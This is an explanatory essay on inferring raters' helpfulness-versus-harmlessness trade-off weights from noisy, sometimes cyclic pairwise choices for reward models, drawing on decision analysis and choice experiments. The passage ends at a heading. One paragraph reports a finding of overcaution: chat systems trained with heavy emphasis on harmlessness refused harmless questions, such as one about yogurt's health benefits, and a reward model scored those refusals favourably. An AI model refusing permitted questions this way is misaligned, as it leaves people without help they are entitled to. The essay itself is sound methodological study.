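# Recovering human trade-off weights from inconsistent pairwise choices, and using them in reward models

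## What a trade-off weight is and why a reward model needs one

A trade-off weight is how much of one thing a person cares about they would give up for one more unit of another. Decision analysts, who help people and governments choose between options that differ in several ways, have had methods for eliciting these weights since at least the 1970s. The weights also matter when training AI chat systems. For instance, a system asked about medicines can give a full answer that someone might misuse or a guarded answer that is less useful to everybody. Developers ask people, called raters, which of two answers they prefer, and each rater's choice depends on how much helpfulness they would give up for a safer answer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, whose scores for the system's answers then guide the system's training. If the weight implied by the scores differs from the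 raters' own, training pushes the system towards trade-offs that the raters would reject.

Raters don't state this rate as a number, so an analyst has to infer it from their choices, which are noisy and sometimes contradict one another.

### From pairwise choices to a single score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used pairwise choices to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. A neural network learned to score clips so that the scores predicted these choices, and the agent trained to earn a high score. Contractors then compared clips of its new behaviour, and the cycle repeated.

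With a language model, the steps are much the same. The chat system writes two responses to one prompt, and a rater picks one. Developers add a component to a trained language model so that it outputs one number, a score, for each response. They adjust this model until the responses that raters picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the chat system so that its responses score well.

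The formula that links scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Writing r(A) for the score of response A:

P(rater picks A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over those choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Adding 5 to every score would not change any probability, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The same text therefore advises developers to judge a reward model by how well it predicts choices held out of training, among other tests, and not to read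 its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

The formula has no separate terms for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers combine examples collected for both aims in one dataset and use a single Bradley-Terry loss to train a model that outputs one number. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, says that this number has to compress helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface they used.

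A single score therefore sets a trade-off weight, whether or not anyone chose it. Suppose one response is 10 points more helpful than another and 10 points less harmless, and the reward model scores the two equally. A point of helpfulness then has the same weight as a point of harmlessness, at least for that pair. If the model scored the more helpful response higher, a point of harmlessness would have less weight than a point of helpfulness. Whenever one response is more helpful and the other more harmless, the scores imply some relative weight for harmlessness, and the chat system is trained with that weight.

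### Defining the weight

An attribute is one measurable consideration on which options differ. In an invented example, a rater scores responses on two attributes, helpfulness (h) and harmlessness (s), each from 0 to 100 with higher numbers better, and the rater's overall value for a response is

V = h + w·s

The trade-off weight w is the number of helpfulness points the rater would give up for one more point of harmlessness. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) similarly defines a value trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to make up for a loss on another.

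Take response A with h = 70 and s = 40, and response B with h = 60 and s = 50. Their values are 70 + 40w and 60 + 50w, so B is worth more exactly when 10w is greater than 10. A rater who picks B has a w above 1. It might be 1.1 or 40; the choice is the same. In general, a choice compares w with a threshold, which is the difference in helpfulness divided by the difference in harmlessness, and the rater's pick shows only on which side of the threshold w lies. Further choices with other thresholds close in on it:

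| More helpful option | More harmless option | Rater picks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 70, s = 40 | h = 60, s = 50 | the more harmless | w is above 1 |
| h = 80, s = 40 | h = 50, s = 50 | the more helpful | w is below 3 |
| h = 75, s = 45 | h = 55, s = 55 | the more harmless | w is above 2 |

Three choices put w between 2 and 3. If the rater never errs, each further choice with a threshold in the middle of the remaining interval halves it, so three more would leave an interval of width 0.125. A pair adds no information when one response is better on both attributes, because any positive w predicts the same pick. A pair with a threshold of 10 also adds none once w is known to be below 3.

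Adding up weighted attributes assumes that the rater's preferences meet certain conditions. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) give two in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. The first is that preferences over some of the attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. The UK government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) illustrates this with a restaurant, where most diners can choose a main dish without looking at the wine list, but their choice of wine may depend on the dish. The second is that a given improvement on one attribute is worth the same at every level of the rest. In the invented example, a move from 40 to 50 on harmlessness must be worth as much in a nearly useless answer as in an excellent one. The equation V = h + w·s also requires that ten points be worth the same at the bottom of a scale as at the top. A rater who regards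 any response below 20 on harmlessness as unacceptable, however helpful, breaks these conditions, so no single w describes that rater over the whole scale.

### Units, importance and share of decisions

Because w is a ratio of points to points, its size depends on the scales. Suppose the rater above has a w of 2, and harmlessness is then marked from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. One new point is worth ten old ones, so the same rater now has a w of 20. Keeping w at 2 would change the decision. B beats A by 160 to 150 on the original scales, but A beats B by 78 to 70 when harmlessness is out of 10. Steele and colleagues' *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2009) warns that in practical work, if analysts hold the weights constant, the final ranking depends on the scoring scales they chose. *Multi-criteria analysis* makes the comparison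 with temperature, where a Celsius degree covers nine-fifths as much change as a Fahrenheit degree although both scales have a stretch from 0 to 100. A report that "raters have a weight of 2" therefore needs to name both scales.

A rating of importance, unlike a trade-off weight, does not refer to an amount of anything. A rater asked how important harmlessness is may well answer "nine out of ten" or "three times as important as helpfulness". Several popular methods of decision analysis nevertheless start from such ratings. In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty set out in 1980, people compare attributes two at a time on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance), and the analyst computes weights from the resulting table of ratios. Sun and colleagues distinguish these weights, which represent each attribute's marginal contribution to overall value, from the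 compensatory weights of multi-attribute value theory, which determine how large a gain on one attribute must be to make up for a loss on another.

A compensatory weight can be tested by finding two options between which the person is indifferent. If the rater is indifferent between a response with h = 100 and s = 0 and one with h = 0 and s = 50, then 100 = 50w, so w is 2. The claim that harmlessness is "three times as important" can't be tested this way because it has several possible meanings. It could mean that w is 3, that moving harmlessness from its worst to its best level is worth three times the same move on helpfulness, or only that harmlessness comes to mind first.

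The two kinds of answer can differ widely, depending on the range of the options. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) tells analysts not to derive weights from importance alone, and gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety is highly important to them, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, it should get a low weight. Weights in this tradition usually apply to the whole distance between the worst and the best option, called the swing, so they should grow with that distance. In the invented example, w applies to a single point on a fixed scale and should not change with the range, while the weight on the harmlessness swing is w times the range. If helpfulness runs from 20 to 90 across the available responses and harmlessness only from 78 to 82, a rater with a w of 2 gives the helpfulness swing a weight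 of 70 and the harmlessness swing a weight of 8.

People who rate importance directly do not seem to adjust their weights to the range of outcomes. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments that varied this range. Direct importance weights did not change with it. Weights from trade-off questions and from comparisons of swings did, but by less than the theory requires, so asking about amounts only partly solves the problem. In *Best-worst Tradeoff method* (2022), Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei describe setting weights by perceived importance alone as an obvious shortcoming of some methods.

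The share of decisions that an attribute settles also differs from its weight, because it depends on which options appear. If nearly all prompts are innocent, the responses hardly differ in harmlessness, so helpfulness determines almost every comparison, even for a rater who would give up a lot of helpfulness to avoid harm. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) separated the two quantities by using regression to infer the decision rules of 14 people under three patterns of correlation between the pieces of information they were given. The raw regression weights, which correspond to w, did not change significantly across the patterns. Correlations and standardised weights, both common measures of an attribute's influence, did change.

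When people say how important an attribute is, they seem to mean something closer to its influence than to its weight. In *Judgments of importance revisited*, Pajala, Korhonen and Wallenius (2019) asked people to compare the importance of four criteria and then choose between apartments described on those criteria. The importance judgements made more sense as reports of impact, roughly an attribute's weight multiplied by how much it varies, than as reports of the weight itself. Although this is only one experiment about apartments, it gives a developer good reason not to survey raters on how much they care about harmlessness and use the result as w.

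### The argument for eliciting weights

If importance ratings will not do, the alternative is to put trade-offs to raters and work back from their choices. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. A rater has a reasonably stable w.
2. The rater's choices reveal it despite errors.
3. The attributes in the elicitation task are those that matter in real responses.
4. The reward model can use w as elicited.

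The conclusion is that elicitation recovers the weights raters place on competing considerations. Read strictly, it requires only the first three premises, but it is useful to a developer only if the fourth is also true.

Stability and error are separate issues. A rater with a fixed w could still misclick one time in ten, and a rater who answers without contradiction on Monday could have a different w by Friday. In *Can a linear value function explain choices?*, Korhonen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2012) found that people's choices are seldom fully consistent with a linear value function, but that removing a suitable 10% of the responses made most people consistent. This is encouraging for both premises, though the removed responses may include real exceptions as well as slips. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) departs from the stability premise by modelling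 a rater's judgement as a set of attributes and weights that both depend on the prompt and the two responses being compared. The paper assumes this dependence and does not measure how much the weights change, but if the assumption is right, w is a property of the comparison more than of the rater.

The third premise is open to doubt because the invented rater had an easy task, with two labelled numbers per response. Real responses have no such labels, and they differ in tone, length and accuracy all at once. A weight measured on the easy task will predict choices between real responses only if the rater perceives the same two attributes in them and trades them off at the same rate. An ordinary preference label does not record which attributes the rater considered.

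Fourth, the rater's s and the reward model's s may be different quantities with the same name. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports such a case with a harmlessness reward model for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Chat systems trained with a heavy emphasis on harmlessness refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals favourably, while a second harmlessness model, kept out of training, penalised them. A developer who multiplied the first model's score by a carefully elicited w of 2 would give up two points of helpfulness for each point of something other than what the rater meant by harmlessness.

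## Noise, cycles and shifting weights in pairwise choice

Suppose the rater from the invented example compares three responses: A with h = 80 and s = 40, B with h = 70 and s = 50, and C with h = 60 and s = 60. The rater picks A over B, B over C, and then C over A. These choices form a cycle, which violates transitivity, the condition that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. No single value of w fits all three choices, because every pair has a threshold of 1. The first two choices imply that w is below 1, and the third implies that it is above 1.

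There are three possible explanations. The rater may have a fixed w of 0.9 and have made a mistake on the last pair, by misreading a response or clicking the wrong button. The rater's w may have changed, from 0.9 for two of the pairs to 1.1 for the other. Or the rater may follow a rule that produces cycles without any mistake, such as ignoring harmlessness differences of less than 15 points and picking the more harmless response whenever the difference is larger.

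An analyst who asks each question once can't tell these apart, but repeating the questions helps. The table uses invented rates of error and change to show how often the rater would make each choice over many repetitions. The last column adds a pair with a threshold of 10, in which one response is 50 points more helpful and 5 points less harmless than the other.

| Explanation | A over B | B over C | C over A | More helpful response when the threshold is 10 |
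|---|---|---|---|---|
| w is always 0.9, with a mistake on one choice in five | 80% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| w is 0.9 on four occasions in five and 1.1 on the fifth | 80% | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| The rater ignores harmlessness differences under 15 points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random mistakes and a changing weight w produce the same choice frequencies for A, B and C. They differ only on the pair with a threshold of 10, which a rater with a w near 1 gets wrong only through random error. To separate error from change, an analyst therefore needs some questions with obvious answers, even though those questions add nothing to the estimate of w.

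### Weak stochastic transitivity

Because people's choices vary when they face the same question again, researchers often test transitivity on how frequently people choose each option. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. A rater with fixed weights w and random errors meets this condition if they pick the more valuable response more often than not. The Bradley-Terry model also implies it, because the response with the higher score has a more than 50% chance of being chosen, and A can't score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

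Random error can still produce a cycle in a single run through the three pairs. If the rater errs with probability e on each pair, the chance of a cycle is e(1 − e), which is 9% when e is 10% and 25% when the rater guesses. The chance that two answers to the same question disagree is 2e(1 − e). Error alone should therefore produce cycles about half as often as disagreements between repeated answers, which gives a rough check on the experiments below.

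Someone can violate weak stochastic transitivity without having cyclical preferences. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a student who lets his adviser choose between two meeting places at a time. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, so her ranking is A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. She prefers A to B on two of the three days, B to C on two, and C to A on two. Her majority choices therefore form a cycle, although her ranking is transitive every day. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with days in place of voters.

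Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore preferred a different test, the triangle inequality. Any transitive order agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so if a person's choices come from a mixture of transitive orders, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A can't add up to more than 2. The adviser's add up to exactly 2. Regenwetter and his co-authors also imagine a colleague of hers who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. He satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but his probabilities around the cycle add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so no mixture of transitive orders could produce his choices.

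The adviser's three rankings could not all come from V = h + w·s with a changing w. As w rises, the choice in each pair switches at most once, from the more helpful response to the more harmless one. If w varies at random from question to question, the majority choice in every pair therefore matches the choice at the rater's median w, and these majority choices can't form a cycle. Random variation in w causes few problems, because an analyst with enough answers can recover the median and can tell how widely w varies from how quickly choices switch as the threshold rises.

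A majority cycle would need another explanation. A third attribute, such as length, might have its own varying weight, or w might depend systematically on the question. The rule of ignoring small differences is an example of the latter, since it amounts to using a w of zero when the difference in harmlessness is small and a very high w when it is large.

### How often people choose in cycles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce cycles by getting people to ignore small differences. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize fell at each step (from $28.00 to $22.40 in a later replication with updated prizes). Someone who treats neighbouring chances as equal will pick the larger prize in each neighbouring pair. But the difference in chances between the two extreme gambles may be too large to ignore,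 so the same person may pick the better chance there, which would create a cycle. Tversky attributed his participants' choices to a rule called a lexicographic semiorder (Regenwetter and Guo, *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?*).

Tversky selected eight of 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time, and by this measure he found cycles.

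When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data, they found that six of the eight people had exceeded the limits for a mixture of transitive orders, but only one had done so significantly. Of 107 other data sets, which pooled choices from many people, four exceeded the limits significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, who made 818 choices each. One student exceeded the limits significantly.

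The number of cycles in a student's choices was a poor guide to whether those choices violated the mixture model. Taken round by round, each student's choices in each set of gambles could contain up to 100 cyclic triples. The cases that did not significantly violate the model had between 0 and 55, while the two that did had 29 and 46.

This is good evidence against Tversky's conclusion but weaker evidence that people's preferences are transitive. Someone who cycles in one direction half the time and in the other direction the rest of the time would choose each gamble in a pair 50% of the time, and would easily pass the test. The results also don't support a fixed w, because the mixture model allows a person's preferences to change from one moment to the next, as long as they are transitive at each moment. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices between gambles fitted any lexicographic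 semiorder, which is evidence against the particular rule Tversky proposed.

Researchers may also have found few cycles because they showed everybody the same gambles, which might lead only some people to cycle. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) therefore fitted the gambles to each person. They first measured how each of 54 students valued sums of money and how strongly regret affected their choices, where regret means comparing what they would win with what the other gamble would have paid. They then built 14 sets of three gambles for each student, designed so that a regret-averse person would cycle.

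Simulated students who followed regret theory, with errors added, cycled more than 25% of the time under every set of assumptions. Real students cycled in about 10% of cases on average, ranging from 6% to 20% depending on the set. When the experimenters repeated questions from this part of the experiment, students gave the same answer 73% of the time. By the rough check above, random error alone would produce cycles in about 13% of cases, so regret is not needed to explain the cycles.

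The check gives a different result for the 100-student experiment in *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018). Butler and Pogrebna started from a probability puzzle in which investment A pays 4 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 1, B always pays 3, and C pays 5 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 2. A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A five times in nine, so someone who always picks the likelier winner chooses in a cycle. They adapted such sets, partly by judgement, into ten triples of lotteries over which ordinary preferences might also cycle.

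Students' choices formed cycles in 18% to 59% of cases, depending on the triple, and in 26.5% on average, compared with 6% in a control triple. Students changed their answers to about 32% of repeated questions, but error at that rate would produce cycles in only about 16% of cases. Students who answered more consistently cycled more often, the opposite of what we would expect if the cycles were mistakes.

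The most effective triple was X, which paid £15 with probability 2/3 and otherwise £3; Y, which paid £10 for certain; and Z, which paid £27 with probability 1/3 and otherwise £5. Students chose Y over X 71.5% of the time, Z over Y 64.5% of the time and X over Z 73% of the time. As proportions, these sum to 2.09, slightly above the limit of 2 for a mixture of transitive orders, though the excess is small enough to be due to chance.

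Choices among all three lotteries are more informative. Students ranked Y first 48.5% of the time, although they had chosen it over Z in only 35.5% of pairwise choices. Anyone who ranks Y first must also prefer it to Z, so no fixed mixture of transitive orders fits both figures. Butler and Pogrebna conclude that many of the cycles are genuine, but they accept that adding a third lottery also changes how students weigh chances against prizes, which could produce the same figures.

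The direction of the cycles is harder to explain. Most ran opposite to the cycle in the puzzle that inspired the design, so the students were not simply picking the likelier winner. Small changes to the payoffs of the triple above reduced the number of cycles from 119 in 200 cases to 42. The two results are compatible because Baillon and colleagues tested sets chosen using a particular theory, while Butler and Pogrebna searched for sets that produced cycles. Cycles seem to be real but to depend on unusual combinations of options. A developer who picks pairs of responses without trying to produce cycles will probably see few of them, although all this evidence comes from gambles rather than written answers.

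When a rule produces cycles, no value of w reproduces the rater's choices, and collecting more answers doesn't change that. The analyst can still calculate a best-fitting w, but it will depend on how far apart the options are. For the invented rater who ignores differences under 15 points, questions with 10-point differences in harmlessness would give a w near zero, and questions with 20-point differences would give a very large one.

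### Consistent answers within a group of questions

A person can avoid cycles and still lack stable weights. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) asked members of an Israeli online panel for their ideal division of a public budget among several issues, such as government ministries, and then asked them to choose between pairs of budgets that departed from it. They excluded anyone who failed either of two check questions by not choosing their own ideal budget.

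One of their polls tested whether people rank departures from their ideal budget the same way when the departures are large as when they are small. Participants first made pairwise comparisons among three budgets, each of which gave 80% to one issue and 10% to each of the other two. The researchers then moved each budget a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way towards the participant's ideal, and asked for the same three comparisons at each step. Each participant therefore made 12 choices, in four groups of three.

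For a participant whose ideal is 50, 30 and 20, the halfway versions of the lopsided budgets are (30, 20, 50), (30, 55, 15) and (65, 20, 15). Moving halfway to the ideal halves every departure from it, so the proportions between the departures stay the same. Someone who adds up the departures with a fixed weight for each issue should therefore rank the three budgets in the same order at every step.

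Of the 76 participants, 69 (90.8%) had no cycle in any of the four groups, but only 26 (34.2%, 95% confidence interval 24% to 45%) kept the same order across groups. Amster and colleagues describe this as a difference between local consistency (within a group) and global consistency (across groups).

Evenly spread mistakes do not explain the gap. If participants had been equally likely to make a mistake on every choice, the small number of cycles would imply a mistake on about one choice in 40, and roughly three-quarters of participants would have kept one order. Mistakes on near ties could explain it. Someone who clearly prefers one budget, but is indifferent between the other two and picks between them at random, would never cycle but would keep the same order only one time in eight. No participant was given the same pair twice, so the poll can't distinguish near-indifference from weights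 that really changed.

The size of the departures might have helped to settle this, but the paper is confusing on this point. Agreement with the order predicted from the lopsided budgets rose from 74% at the first step towards the ideal to 83% and then 85%. Amster and colleagues attribute the rise to clearer differences between the budgets, although by their formula the budgets become more alike as they approach the ideal.

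In another of their polls, 65 people ranked three budgets, each concentrating a change on one issue, at four sizes of change. Only 12 ranked the issues consistently, as fixed issue weights would require. But two of the four changes were cuts, so a person with stable weights who minds a cut more than an equal increase would also have ranked the issues inconsistently.

A simpler test gave a more favourable result. The researchers asked 31 people whose ideal budget gave two issues the same amount which of the two should gain at the other's expense. They asked each person ten times, and thirteen people favoured the same issue every time. Many people evidently care more about one issue than another, even if they do not trade them off at the same rate for changes of every size.

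A check for cycles would pass nine people in ten, so an analyst trying to recover w could miss that it varies with the size of the differences. If it does, an estimate from one set of questions is an average over those questions, and a different set would give a different estimate. More answers to the same questions would make that average more precise but not more widely applicable. The analyst would have to ask about the same trade-off at several sizes and at several points on each scale, including those at which real responses differ.

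### Why informative questions produce more errors

The halving procedure for finding w asks questions whose thresholds lie closer and closer to it, and works if the rater never errs. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, give reasons to expect the most errors on exactly these questions. In their theory, a person receives a noisy impression of which option is better, and the impression is clearer when the options involve less of a trade-off. They measure the ease of a comparison by a ratio. The numerator is the difference in overall value, and the denominator adds up the differences on each attribute, all counted as positive. In the notation of the invented example:

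ease = |V(A) − V(B)| / (|difference in h| + w·|difference in s|)

If one response is better on both attributes, the numerator and denominator are equal and the ratio is 1, its highest possible value. If one response is more helpful and the other more harmless, the advantages partly cancel in the numerator but still add up in the denominator. Writing t for the threshold of the pair, the formula simplifies to |t − w| / (t + w). For a rater with a w of 2:

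| Threshold of the pair | Ease of comparison |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 0.11 |
| 2.1 | 0.02 |

The ratio approaches zero as the threshold approaches w, and at zero the person is guessing.

Shubatt and Yang tested the theory on choices between goods with several attributes, between lotteries, and between payments at different dates. For the goods, the experimenters set the value of each attribute, so one option was objectively worth more and choosing the other was an error. Errors were more than four times as common at the lowest ratios as at the highest. When the ratio was low, people also changed their answers more often and said they were less sure of them. The theory accounted for about 70% of the predictable variation in choices between these goods, so other things affect difficulty too.

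In a Bradley-Terry model whose scores follow V, doubling the differences in both helpfulness and harmlessness doubles the gap between the scores and makes the rater's choice more reliable. In Shubatt and Yang's formula, the same change doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio stays the same. If their theory is right, question designers cannot make the choice easier by making the responses more extreme in this way.

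Real responses are also likely to be harder to compare than a pair of labelled scores. Suppose one response is 30 points more helpful and 10 points less harmless, and w is 2, so the ease is 10/50, or 0.2. If its better tone also adds 10 points and its awkward length subtracts 10, the difference in value is still 10, but the denominator rises to 70 and the ease falls to 0.14.

Such errors can badly distort the halving procedure's estimate. Suppose a rater's w is 2.4, and earlier answers have correctly placed it between 2 and 3. The next question has a threshold of 2.5, so the rater's answer is close to a coin toss. A wrong answer narrows the interval to between 2.5 and 3, and no later answer can widen it to include 2.4.

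Repeating the question and taking the majority answer reduces random error, but only slowly when the rater is often wrong. If a rater is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right 97% of the time. If they are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three answers and 85% with 25. Random error is the easiest inconsistency to deal with, because enough answers will average it out. But the last decimal place of w takes far more answers to estimate than the first, so an analyst may do better to accept a range.

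Consistency in choice is only partly a general trait, according to Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*. They compared two years of supermarket purchases by 1,055 shoppers with the same people's decisions in an experiment on dividing money between two risky accounts. Shoppers' consistency in the supermarket did not correlate with their consistency in the experiment. In a second group of 302 people, consistency correlated moderately across three experimental tasks. Recruiting only raters who pass a consistency test might therefore select people who will answer similar questions consistently, without showing who will be consistent when comparing real responses.

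In Shubatt and Yang's theory, errors in single pairs do not favour either side, since the person still picks the better option more often than not. But difficulty in comparing options can bias an estimate when people value an option against a list of amounts. The amounts are easy to rank against one another but hard to compare with the option, so its valuation drifts towards the middle of the list. If an analyst offers a rater a list of trade-offs from 0 to 10 helpfulness points per harmlessness point, an answer near 5 may partly reflect the list's range.

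## Menus of choices against a fixed amount

An analyst who expects a rater to make mistakes can ask a set of questions that doesn't depend on the rater's earlier answers. An anchored menu is a list of pairwise choices in which the amount on one side, called the anchor, stays fixed while the amount on the other side varies. Someone with a stable trade-off weight should pick the fixed side when the other amount is small, and the other side when it is large. The amount at which their choice changes is the switch point, and dividing it by the anchor gives the weight w. If a rater prefers 10 harmlessness points to 12 helpfulness points, but prefers 14 helpfulness points to those 10 harmlessness points, the switch point is about 13 and w is about 1.3.

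### The welfare trade-off task

Psychologists use menus of this kind to measure how much people value someone else's welfare relative to their own. In the welfare trade-off task, people choose between money for themselves and money for another person. Their choices give a welfare trade-off ratio, which is a trade-off weight with the participant's own money in place of helpfulness and the other person's money in place of harmlessness.

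Sizemore and Baker (2024), in *Perceiving greater commitment increases selfishness among disagreeable people*, gave a version with 60 choices to 307 people in romantic relationships. In one item, participants indicated whether they would rather receive $55 or have their partner receive $49. In each of six sets of ten choices, the partner's amount was fixed at $45, $49, $63, $72, $94 or $101, while the participant's own amount varied.

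To score a set, Sizemore and Baker took the smallest amount the participant accepted and the largest amount the participant turned down, divided each by the amount the partner would otherwise get, and averaged the two ratios. In their example, the partner's amount is $63, and the participant takes $65 but turns down $57. The ratios are 1.03 and 0.90, which average 0.97, so this participant would give up about 97 cents for the partner to gain a dollar. The final score is the average over the six sets.

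Participants who lived with their partners chose between minutes of household chores instead of money, because couples who live together often share their finances and money for one would benefit both. Raters could have a similar problem. A rater who finds a warning about side effects useful may think it makes a response both more harmless and more helpful, and a menu would then overstate how much they care about harmlessness for its own sake.

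Using several anchors averages out some random error and tests whether a person has a stable ratio. If they do, their switch point would rise in proportion to the anchor. Suppose instead that a participant takes any amount above $60 and otherwise lets the partner have the money, regardless of how much the partner gets. This rule implies a ratio of 1.33 in the $45 set and 0.59 in the $101 set. The participant's average over all six sets is 0.93, which looks ordinary, so an analyst has to compare the sets before averaging them.

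Shorter versions suit very large surveys. Sun, Spadaro and colleagues (2026), in *Interpersonal value regulates infection-risky social contact across 61 societies*, used a brief version with 42,756 people, each of whom thought of their closest friend, an acquaintance, a stranger or an enemy. In every society, people with a higher ratio for that person were more comfortable with contact that risked infection, such as drinking from the same bottle. The average correlation was 0.43, so the ratio predicts something besides choices about money. However, the task could only return ratios between −0.45 and 1.55, so it could not distinguish between people whose ratios were above 1.55. Any menu has such limits, which the analyst sets by choosing the amounts.

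### Switching back creates a cycle

In an invented example, a rater completes two menus. Each choice is between two improvements to the same basic response. Each row of Menu 1 offers either 10 more points of harmlessness (S) or some number of extra points of helpfulness (H). Menu 2 doubles all the amounts, so each row has the same threshold in both menus.

| Threshold | Menu 1: helpfulness points against 10 harmlessness points | Choice | Menu 2: helpfulness points against 20 harmlessness points | Choice |
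|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | S | 4 | S |
| 0.4 | 4 | S | 8 | S |
| 0.6 | 6 | S | 12 | S |
| 0.8 | 8 | H | 16 | S |
| 1.0 | 10 | S | 20 | H |
| 1.2 | 12 | S | 24 | S |
| 1.4 | 14 | H | 28 | H |
| 1.6 | 16 | H | 32 | H |
| 1.8 | 18 | H | 36 | H |
| 2.0 | 20 | H | 40 | H |

The rater always picks harmlessness up to a threshold of 0.6 and always picks helpfulness from 1.4 upwards. Between 0.6 and 1.4, the answers conflict. In Menu 1, the rater prefers 8 helpfulness points to 10 harmlessness points, which implies w is below 0.8. The rater then turns down offers of 10 and 12 helpfulness points for the same 10 harmlessness points, which implies w is above 1.2.

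These choices form a cycle if the rater also prefers more helpfulness to less:

1. The rater picks 8 helpfulness points over 10 harmlessness points.
2. The rater picks 10 harmlessness points over 10 helpfulness points.
3. By transitivity, the rater should therefore prefer 8 helpfulness points to 10 helpfulness points.
4. But more helpfulness is better than less, so the rater prefers 10 to 8.

The same argument applies whenever someone accepts one amount and then turns down a larger one. Menu 1 contains two such pairs (8 and 10, and 8 and 12), and Menu 2 contains one (20 and 24). The argument relies on step 4, which assumes a choice the rater never made, but it doesn't need the equation V = h + w·s or any particular w. The assumption is safe for labelled points but less so for real responses, because a rater may think that extra detail makes an answer worse.

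The menus also conflict with each other, but this doesn't create a cycle. At a threshold of 0.8, the rater picks 8 helpfulness points over 10 harmlessness points in Menu 1, and 20 harmlessness points over 16 helpfulness points in Menu 2. No single w fits both choices, but a rater with transitive preferences could still make them by ranking 20 harmlessness points first, then 16 helpfulness points, then 8 helpfulness points, then 10 harmlessness points. That rater's weight would rise with the size of the gains. This explanation fails at the next row, where the rater picks harmlessness in the smaller menu and helpfulness in the larger one.

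Sizemore and Baker's scoring rule would hide all of this. In Menu 1 the smallest amount of helpfulness the rater accepts is 8 and the largest the rater turns down is 12, which gives ratios of 0.8 and 1.2 and an average of 1.0. In Menu 2 the rule gives 1.1. Other ways of reading the menus give different answers:

| Rule | Menu 1 | Menu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the first change from S to H | 0.7 | 0.9 |
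| Average of the smallest amount accepted and the largest turned down | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Midpoint of the last change from S to H | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The three rules give the same estimate when a person switches once, but if the person switches back, the estimate depends on which rule the analyst chooses. The analyst can avoid picking a switch point by finding the w that is consistent with the most choices, or by fitting a statistical model of the errors.

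### How often people switch more than once

Most people switch only once, even when the questions come in random order. Gross, Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Helping is Risky*, ran two studies in which people made three series of choices for real money. In the helping series, for instance, participants could keep 15 units and leave another person with nothing, or choose an option that gave both of them the same smaller amount. The share of participants with a single switch point was:

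| Series | Study 1 (146 people) | Study 2 (154 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 86% | 76% |
| Helping | 82% | 73% |
| Helping at a risk | 83% | 77% |

Participants in the second study had taken one of two drugs or a placebo, but Gross and colleagues found no statistical evidence that the drugs made choices less consistent. They describe repeated switching as intransitive choice, in line with the argument above, but they treated it as noise and averaged the switch points of anyone who had several. Leaving those people out did not change their conclusions.

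These figures imply few mistakes. The series about risk had 21 questions each. If people were equally likely to make a mistake on every question, an error rate of about 1% would account for the results of the first study, and 1.5% for those of the second. By contrast, students in the experiments designed to produce cycles changed about three in ten of their answers when they saw a question again, probably because most questions in a menu are far from the person's switch point, and therefore easier than the questions in those experiments. A single switch point is good evidence that someone understood the task, but much weaker evidence that they could reliably tell a threshold of 1.2 from one of 1.4, since only one or two questions test that.

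### Replacing the menu with a slider

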